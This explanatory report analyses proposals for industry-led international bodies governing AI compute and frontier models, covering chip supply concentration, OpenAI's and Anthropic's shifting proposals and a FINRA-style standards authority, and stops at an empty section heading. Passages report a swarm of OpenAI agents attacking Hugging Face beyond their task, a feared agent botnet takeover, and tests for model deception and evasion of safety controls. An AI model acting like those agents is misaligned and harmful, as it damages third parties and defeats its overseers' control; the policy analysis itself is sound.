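# Industry-led international bodies for AI compute and frontier AI: legitimacy, capture and security

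## What is an industry-led body for AI compute?

An industry-led international body for AI compute is an international organisation in which AI companies hold most of the power over the rules, money, staff or testing. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. No company-led body allocates compute internationally today. AI companies have proposed international bodies, but mostly for safety standards, testing and access to finished AI models, while markets and government export rules determine who gets the chips. These proposals are easy to confuse with chip allocation because several of the same companies matter in both, and a body that began with standards could end up affecting chips as well.

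### Training, running and releasing a model

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, as well as skilled people to work with all three. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is an especially good place for outsiders to intervene.

A model acquires its abilities during training. The developer feeds it a huge quantity of text, images or other data, and chips perform arithmetic that adjusts its parameters (often called weights), the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one small calculation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its later GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold rise.

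Inference is running a trained model on an input to compute an output. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service answers millions of people all day, and Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that most AI compute went to inference. The balance differs between companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. A rule that caps only training runs would therefore leave a lot of AI compute untouched.

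A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Companies that develop these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. That highest level rises quickly. Between 2010 and early 2023, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, largely because developers spent more on bigger clusters of chips.

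After training a model, the developer can publish its parameters (weights) or keep them private. If the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough compute can download, run and alter it. Nobody can recall the copies. The weights of a closed model stay on servers that the developer controls or rents. Customers send requests to the model, and the developer can refuse to serve them. A body that wants to decide who uses a finished model therefore has to act before the weights are published.

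### Why regulators reach for the chips

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to regulate than the other inputs to AI. Outsiders can detect it, whoever holds it can keep others from using it, people can measure how much there is, and very few companies make it. All four reasons hold up reasonably well, though none holds completely.

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it usually needs permits and a large power connection. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. But an inspector who finds the building still doesn't know what the chips are computing. The operator has to keep records of that and share them, which raises privacy problems.

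Whoever has an AI chip can disconnect everyone else from it, and two users can't use the same capacity at the same time. Ideas are harder to restrict. For example, in the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

Counting AI chips takes care because they differ so much in power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. The totals are estimates because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, and most of Epoch's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Peak performance can also differ from performance in use. A regulator that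 could compel companies to report would know more about sales than Epoch does, but it would still face this second problem.

Governments have nevertheless used compute as a trigger for scrutiny. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Belfield concedes that regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct. But developers and governments often discover those abilities only after training has finished, whereas a developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts.

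### Who makes the chips, and who holds them

A single international body is probably conceivable only because supply is so concentrated. Belfield finds only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, lists dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

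Chip design is the first link. Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. Nvidia's lead may be shrinking. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia now has 39% of the deals in which leading AI developers commit to future compute, down from over 80% in 2023–2025, though this estimate is based on the bank's reading of contracts, not a count of chips in use. In China, most of the lead is already gone. Nvidia had 34% of that market in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, according to IDC data in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). A body that relied on American chip designers for its leverage would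 therefore have limited influence in China.

Nvidia designs its chips but relies on foundries to make them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those shares include chips for phones and laptops. Production is more concentrated for AI, where TSMC makes almost every leading chip, according to Stanford HAI. TrendForce also found that TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5/4-nanometre production lines were fully booked, with AI chips accounting for much of the demand. When orders exceed capacity, the foundry and its customers currently decide who waits.

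The foundry in turn depends on lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips need lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier.

Cloud companies, the last link in the supply chain, buy chips in bulk and rent out computing time. Amazon had 26% of the cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Only about a third of that market is specific to AI, so ownership of AI chips is a better guide to who holds compute. By that measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's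 *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter.

Frontier labs mostly rent their compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that those two and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of some 16 million in operation worldwide. Adding the labs inside Google and Meta brings the total to roughly 6 million on Epoch's median estimates. "Industry" therefore covers companies in quite different positions. A group of frontier labs could agree on how to test models, but it couldn't ration the world's compute without the cloud companies and chip designers, whose business is selling or renting it. Google belongs to both groups, which would give it unusual weight in either kind of body.

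### Four jobs that a body could do

An international body could allocate compute, limit its use, set standards and test for compliance, or control access to finished models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) has a longer list of functions, divided along similar lines. Existing arrangements show that a body can do one of these jobs without doing the others.

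Allocating compute means deciding who gets how much. The US National AI Research Resource does this nationally, giving researchers outside the big technology companies access to computing power they would otherwise lack, but it has no authority over what OpenAI or Google trains.

Governments can limit compute by denying some buyers access to it through export controls, which are laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or persons. In October 2022 the United States used export controls to stop Chinese organisations from buying the chips most relevant to AI, but these controls did not supply chips to anyone.

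ISO and the IEC, two international standards organisations, have worked on AI standards without having any power over chips. They also show that the third job has two parts, setting standards and checking whether developers meet them. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found early standard-setting for AI but little oversight or certification.

The clearest example of the fourth job is still hypothetical. Ho and colleagues describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would bring cutting-edge AI to societies that lack it. It could give users in poorer countries access to a model without having authority over anyone else's data centre.

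The companies' proposals mainly cover the third job, standards and testing, and part of the fourth, access to models. They don't include a plan for a company-run body that shares out chips among countries.

Governments could link these jobs, though. Belfield imagines an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify each country's rules for frontier AI. Countries without certification could not import advanced chips. This is called conditional access, which means supplying chips, models or markets only to those who accept a set of rules. The people who write the standard would then influence who gets compute without allocating any themselves, so it matters who runs even a modest standards body.

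### Five questions for judging industry control

An organisation's legal form is a poor guide to who runs it, because companies can dominate a charity or a treaty body, not just a trade association. Better guides are who writes the rules, who pays, who sits on the board, who does the testing, and who can overrule the body.

No single answer settles whether a body is industry-led; it depends on whether most of the answers point that way. A state regulator that charges fees, for example, takes the industry's money without handing over control. Company staff may also help to write the rules, which is not suspicious in itself because many of the people who understand frontier AI work at the labs. Sastry and colleagues had a first author at OpenAI, and Ho and colleagues had one at Google DeepMind.

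*Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), calls for an International Compute Governance Consortium that its member states would govern together. Owners of large clusters, including companies, would have to report the clusters' location, capacity and users. The consortium would also draw up standards for the use and distribution of compute. It would not manage access to compute at first, but its designers hope that a later organisation might.

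The World Council for Safe Compute, an invented example, has offices in Geneva, a former prime minister as its president and a charter that repeatedly refers to humanity.

| Question | In the charter | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | A technical committee open to all experts | Most members are on loan from frontier labs |
| Who pays? | Governments and companies, voluntarily | Five companies provide four-fifths of the budget and can leave at a year's notice |
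| Who sits on the board? | Nine public members and six from companies | Any new rule needs ten of the fifteen votes |
| Who does the testing? | Approved laboratories | Developers test their own models and send in the results |
| Who can overrule the council? | Member governments review its work every three years | The review ends in advice that the board may decline |

The council is industry-led by the definition at the start of this section, despite its name. Its board is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Passing a rule takes more than the nine votes the public members hold, so the six company members can block any change by voting together. They can't pass a rule alone, but they have little need to, because their colleagues drafted the rules already in force.

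Changing the last answer would alter that verdict the most. If governments could strike out a rule or impose one of their own, the council would look more like a self-regulatory organisation (a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry) with a public supervisor above it. The supervisor would still need to know what developers were doing. Before the 2023 executive order, the US government typically learned about an advanced new model when the company announced it publicly, according to Sastry and colleagues. A supervisor in that position, with only the developers' own test results to read, could overrule the council but would have very little basis for deciding when to do so.

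## What international bodies have AI companies asked for?

OpenAI has made most of the companies' proposals for an international body, and the powers it proposes have become weaker. In 2023 it wanted an authority that could inspect frontier labs and restrict what they released. By September 2026 it wanted shared technical standards that each government could adopt or ignore. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a national regulator that could block a model, although he has also called for international coordination on how fast AI advances.

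### The authority OpenAI wanted in 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* in May 2023. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI dramatically more capable than artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years.

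They expected the world to eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for such systems. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect the developer's systems, require audits and test whether the developer met safety standards. It could also restrict how widely the developer deployed a model and set the level of security around it. The authority could track computing power and energy use to find projects large enough to oversee, but it wouldn't supply compute.

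Altman and his co-founders wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects below the threshold from licences and audits. They also proposed that the authority focus on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Both limits make sense for a body that has to persuade many governments to join. But the threshold determines which companies face inspection, and OpenAI didn't say who would set it.

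The same text also suggested that leading developers could agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit the yearly growth of frontier AI capability to a set amount. Alternatively, major governments could set up a single project for many of the existing efforts to join. A yearly limit needs an agreed way to measure capability, but OpenAI did not propose one.

OpenAI suggested that companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and that individual countries could follow. It didn't explain how a reluctant country would come to join. Its own argument against halting superintelligence shows how hard that might be, since it thought a halt would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail. An authority that only looks for enormous training runs needs less surveillance, because few data centres can host them, but it would still have to inspect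 data centres in countries that may not want it there.

### From an authority to a forum

In July 2024 Altman called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" to help a democratic vision of AI prevail over an authoritarian one (Axios, 2024). The 2023 text had named neither a leading country nor a rival. In November 2025 OpenAI suggested that frontier labs agree on shared safety principles, much as earlier societies had arrived at building codes and fire standards. This would not require a new international body.

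Altman returned to the nuclear comparison at an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. He said the world may need "something like an IAEA", and he wanted it to be able to respond rapidly when circumstances changed, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

In May 2026, as President Trump arrived in China for talks with Xi Jinping, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a US-led body that could include China (Fox Business, *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*). Governments could build it by linking the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, with the AI safety institutes that other countries were setting up. This would be quicker than negotiating a treaty, because some of the institutes already exist, but it wouldn't give any of them the right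 to inspect a lab in another country. Whether the Trump administration would accept China as a member was unclear and is still in dispute. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, thought such conversations were worth having but expected limited results, since each country still had to protect itself from the other.

A month later Altman took the idea to heads of government at the summit of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, in Évian, France. The leaders had lunch with the heads of several AI companies on 17 June. Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang of Meta also attended. Altman sat next to Trump and was the first chief executive to speak, an OpenAI official said in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). The guests discussed an international forum, perhaps led by the United States, that would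 set standards for advanced models.

Lehane told reporters afterwards that the room was "coalescing" around the idea. He now described a forum for democratic countries, which would exclude China. He also hoped the standards would become a route to "continued access to the frontier models". The Trump administration had shut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models the week before, which gave other governments a good reason to like a forum that promised steadier access.

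However, the evidence of agreement is thin because much of this account comes from OpenAI. The same OpenAI official said that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The G20 governments created that board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate financial rules, and its recommendations aren't legally binding. The comparison suggests interest in a forum, but not necessarily in one with binding powers. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) objects in its title to an arrangement without enforcement.

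### Altman's forum, step by step

Sam Altman called for a US-led international forum in the *Financial Times* on 1 July 2026. It would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would set standards, provide impartial analysis of AI systems' capabilities and risks, and then make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Altman said it could govern the labs and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely.

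The last step is conditional access, which requires someone to judge who is following the rules. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* describes a forum that "certifies" countries, companies and safety standards, using access to models and markets as leverage. "Certifies" is Axios's summary, and the passages SiliconANGLE quotes from Altman don't name a certifier. The forum's experts could do the job, or national institutes such as CAISI could do it for their own countries. If each country certified itself, the forum would have little power to withhold access, whereas a US institute that certified everyone would make access depend on the US government.

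Refusing access is harder still, because the forum would own no models. If Chile joined and the forum's experts found that a Chilean company had broken the rules, the forum would need the developer to stop serving that company, or the US government to order the developer to stop. Both can already do this. In June, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to partners that the US government had approved. The forum could restrain the developer or the government only if they had promised in advance to follow its findings. Without that promise, a developer might keep serving a company that broke the rules because it wanted the revenue, and the US government might decline to act against a company from an allied country.

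The forum can put pressure on customers by threatening to withhold models, but that threat wouldn't work against OpenAI, which has its own. If OpenAI broke a rule, member governments would have to be willing to keep its products out of their markets, which is presumably why Axios mentions markets as well as models.

The forum would have less leverage over a country with its own models, because exclusion would deprive that country only of the difference between the forum's models and its own. China therefore has much less to fear from exclusion than Chile does. Open-weight models narrow that difference for everyone. Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, gave the UN Security Council an example in September 2026. When AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese model in its defence because comparable American tools were more restricted,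 according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). This is a single incident and concerns restrictions more than ability, but it shows that customers who can't get what they need from American models sometimes have an alternative.

The forum would therefore have the most leverage over countries that depend on American models, and those countries are the least likely to build a dangerous frontier model themselves. Chips might give it more leverage, but SiliconANGLE's account of Altman's article doesn't mention them.

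Amodei has a clearer answer to who could refuse. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complained that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could respond. He wants a US federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, and he wants it to have the power to block a model's release from its first day, according to Axios. (Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee.)

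OpenAI proposed a weaker federal regulator than Amodei did. It published its plan for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026. The plan would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safety measures, but CAISI's role would not be "to approve or block deployments", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Amodei's agency could stop an American release, but it would have no authority over a lab in Beijing, so his plan leaves the international problem for later.

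### Asking for the power to slow down

The 2023 idea of a speed limit came back in the summer of 2026, and employees asked for it before their companies did. In July, more than 1,300 people who worked at frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP identifies three claims in their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace it is a good way to address those risks. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI research if they had to, rather than a slowdown itself. Governments would need to prepare for this long before anyone decides to do it.

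OpenAI's own plans depended on the same automation. In a mid-2026 post, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. They also argued that OpenAI needed those systems in order to make enough progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. If they are right, slowing automated research might also slow safety work.

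OpenAI was still starting from national rules and building towards international ones. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) described American state and federal rules as groundwork for a US-led global framework. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported that Pachocki went further in early September, calling on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. A few days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do.

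*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published the same month, made the most detailed request to slow down. One reason was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI), which was speeding up progress across the industry. The attack on Hugging Face had also alarmed Amodei, because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

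Amodei's plan has three parts:

- Frontier labs would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that the evaluators could check whether each lab was keeping its safety commitments. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
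- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

He uses "pacing" to mean giving labs enough time to make models safe and evaluators enough time to confirm it, while training continues. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He concedes that some forms of coordination between labs are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. He wants companies to set voluntary standards together while legislation is pending. He also backs restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Countries trying to keep China behind would therefore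 also be asking it to slow down, which makes the third part much harder to negotiate.

The evaluators are the most useful part of the plan for any future international body, because nobody can enforce a limit on the pace of AI development without a way to measure it. Altman said that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the call to pace frontier development but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would be a much weaker measure, because a lab could keep its best model private and use it to build the next one, which is the process that worries Amodei.

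Amodei has since turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legal requirements for risk assessment, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. He also wants the law to pace frontier AI development and set speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

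Critics think the companies are helping to cause the race they describe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to race. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the race was "the product of choices" by the companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Both have a point, but a lab that slowed down alone could still lose ground to its rivals. This is why a common limit is desirable and why it has to bind the companies that ask for it.

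### Standards without a brake

On 21 September OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, its most developed plan for an international arrangement. OpenAI wants the United States to lead an effort to write global technical standards for frontier models, including models that help to build their successors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the work would run through CAISI and national industry bodies and build on a network of safety institutes in countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Kenya. Open and closed developers, independent experts and academics would all help to shape the standards, which should not favour particular companies, countries or business models.

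The standards could cover how labs measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much research happens without people. Labs would also agree which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review, and would classify and report incidents on a common severity scale. OpenAI also wants secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other of new vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

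These measures would be worth having, because governments can't limit the rate of progress without measuring it, and the 2023 speed limit included no way to do so. But OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". National governments would decide whether to put them into law. OpenAI says that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, yet the arrangement it proposes would have no power to stop a lab that went ahead. The closest it comes is a trigger for human review, and the reviewers might well work for the lab.

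OpenAI argues that the United States should lead because of its position in AI and its influence over global finance, trade, defence and technology networks. American leadership could strengthen the networks the country shares with its allies, and a failure to lead might weaken them, according to Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*. The argument is as much about American advantage as about safety, so it may appeal to Washington but gives China, and perhaps some allies, a reason to be wary.

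Two days later Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Altman said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments should shape them. Amodei wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

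The US government, which OpenAI wanted in the lead, was not keen. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). At the Council, his science adviser Michael Kratsios said that countries should build their own expertise and cooperate mainly by sharing best practices. Optional technical standards could probably coexist with that policy, but the inspecting authority proposed in 2023 could not. China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms, but general support for regulation commits China to very little.

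### How far the atomic agency comparison goes

Governments run the IAEA through a general conference of member states and a 35-country board that makes most of the important decisions. Nuclear companies have no votes. Altman's forum would include experts and "others" alongside governments, so it could follow the IAEA's example only if the companies among those others had no vote either.

IAEA inspectors mainly check nuclear material. A country declares what it has, and the inspectors verify that none is missing, since missing material might be going into a weapon. Uranium suits this method because inspectors can weigh and seal it. Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way, but a count wouldn't show how the operator uses them. It wouldn't reveal a theft of model weights either, because the thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place. Evaluators inside a lab would probably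 learn more than visiting inspectors who count chips.

The International Atomic Energy Agency can't make a country stay. North Korea joined in 1974, later expelled inspectors and left in 1994, according to the news site Quartz. In 2019 the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, said it was struggling to keep up with inspections because of budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology. The agency also can't punish countries severely. Its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto a response.

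Those five members are also the states that the main nuclear treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, and the IAEA doesn't police their arsenals. Altman is encouraged that the agency oversaw civilian nuclear energy during the Cold War, even as the United States and the Soviet Union built up their weapons. He is right that rivals can cooperate on a dangerous technology, but the IAEA managed this partly by leaving the most dangerous programmes alone. An AI body would have to start with such programmes, because the most capable models come from the United States and China. It would therefore need more power over its strongest members than the IAEA has ever had.

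The comparison with the IAEA works better for access. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully, and many of them accept inspections in return. Altman's forum would make a similar offer, with AI models in place of reactors. A closed model resembles a reactor that runs on imported fuel, since the supplier can cut off the service. Countries would have much less reason to accept the offer once a good enough open-weight model is available.

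In its September standards plan, OpenAI shifted towards comparisons with aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority. These are better models for its current proposal, which has very little in common with an inspectorate.

| Proposal | Job | Leader | Members | Leverage | Role of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Inspect and restrict projects above a threshold; perhaps cap yearly progress | Not named | Not named | The authority's own powers | Under inspection; could start voluntarily |
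| Altman in Delhi, February 2026 | Coordinate internationally and respond quickly | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Lehane, May 2026 | Set safety standards through linked institutes | United States | Many countries, possibly including China | Not named | Not named |
| Altman's forum, July 2026 | Set standards, analyse risks, provide access | United States | Governments, experts and others | Access to models; markets too, in Axios's account | Follow the rules and supply the models |
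| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July 2026 | Build the option to slow automated AI research | US government | Other countries, through coordination | Not named | Employees signed the letter |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Verify safety practices, set standards, limit the pace | Labs and democratic governments | Democracies first, then authoritarian states if possible | Government backing; chip restrictions on China | Host evaluators and agree on standards |
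| OpenAI, September 2026 | Write standards for measurement, oversight and incident reports | United States, through CAISI | Countries with safety institutes | Only what national governments put into law | Give advice, partly through industry bodies |

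## How would the labs' planned standards authority work?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private body that would write safety standards for frontier models and approve the auditors who check them. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The labs are basing it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. But SAFA would lack the government supervisor that gives FINRA's rules the force of law, so it would depend on its members' willingness to follow its standards. It wouldn't allocate compute. Most of what is known about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to one news outlet.

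### How FINRA regulates brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) names the features that make such an arrangement work: firms have to join, the industry funds the body, and a public agency can direct or veto what it does.

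Because FINRA membership is compulsory, a brokerage that dislikes a rule can't resign and carry on selling shares to the public. Members also fund FINRA, which spares taxpayers the cost but makes the regulator depend on the firms it polices. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors can't have a material business relationship with a member firm, and industry governors must have a current or recent connection with one. If the industry governors voted together, they would need two public governors for a majority.

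FINRA drafts its own rules, but they take effect only once the SEC approves them. This is partly because American courts read the Constitution as barring private bodies from making binding law without government approval. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them, though it rarely does. FINRA enforces the rules itself, with fines and, in serious cases, expulsion. A firm that loses its case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

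Critics complain that FINRA goes easy on large firms, and Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, collects several examples. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting the brokerages that fund it ahead of the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some larger brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In its first year with the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", FINRA labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting judged from public records, such as client complaints, that at least 13 firms deserved the label.

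SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities, so it isn't neutral. A regulator may also need time to start using a new power. Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because he ran the department. It is also more worrying for AI, since a fine of a few million dollars would hardly deter a lab that expects to earn billions from a new model.

### Google's audits and Hassabis's tests

Google adopted the FINRA model in June 2026. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (Google, 2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO) overseen by a federal body such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department.

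Each frontier developer would first publish its own safety framework, setting out levels of risk with matching precautions, security for unreleased model weights and a plan for serious incidents. Outside auditors would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to FARO that it had followed the framework and tested the model properly.

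At this stage, FARO wouldn't require anyone outside the company to test the model. The auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, the company could respond to their findings before they finished the report, and the final report would go to FARO confidentially. These rules protect trade secrets and keep security flaws from attackers. But a company with a weak framework could pass its audit by following that framework. Google expects FARO to require deeper audits of the models once it has technical standards to judge them by.

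Google was less clear about whether the audits would be compulsory. Its president of global affairs, Walker (2026), called them "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, yet the paper's examples are bodies that enforce binding rules on their members. Perhaps the audits would start as voluntary and become compulsory later, but Google gave no date for this.

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that labs share each frontier model with a standards body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It would also look for deception and attempts to get around safety controls. Thirty days seems to be a maximum, so a lab could presumably hand over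 its model much closer to release.

The labs would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every three months.

Labs would share their models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis didn't say who would decide that the tests worked, or by when, so the voluntary phase could go on indefinitely. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Thomas argues that only Congress can fully establish such a system, by passing a new law that compels developers to join and makes the rules binding.

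The tests may not be good enough to rely on this heavily. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that models outgrow benchmarks, that the uncertainty in test results often goes unreported, and that a system can change after it passes. They recommend certifying how a developer tests and monitors its models, rather than the model itself at a single point in time. This approach is closer to Google's audits than to Hassabis's pass-or-fail test, although they would want auditors to have much more access than Google offers.

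### Who would have to take part

Google would start with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. By the estimate in the first section, GPT-4's training run used a fifth of that. Google considers compute a crude measure of risk. It wants FARO or a federal standards institute to quickly replace the threshold with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks, or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

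Hassabis would use benchmarks from the beginning, chosen by the standards body. Models below the threshold would be exempt, which should spare most startups and universities. Startups, foreign companies and developers of open-weight models would still have to submit any frontier model they built.

Hassabis also wants the body to update the threshold as AI improves. If the threshold rises with the best models, a model that needed a review this year could escape one next year while being just as useful to an attacker. He has reason to worry about this, since he predicted in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that open-source models could have today's hacking abilities, and far more serious ones, within 18 months. A threshold fixed at a dangerous level of ability would avoid the problem, but it would cover more developers every year, including many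 of the small ones he wants to exempt.

Thomas would let the government supervisor set the threshold, because the threshold determines who bears the cost of the rules and who votes on them. Companies that are already members have an interest in where it is set.

### The board and the money

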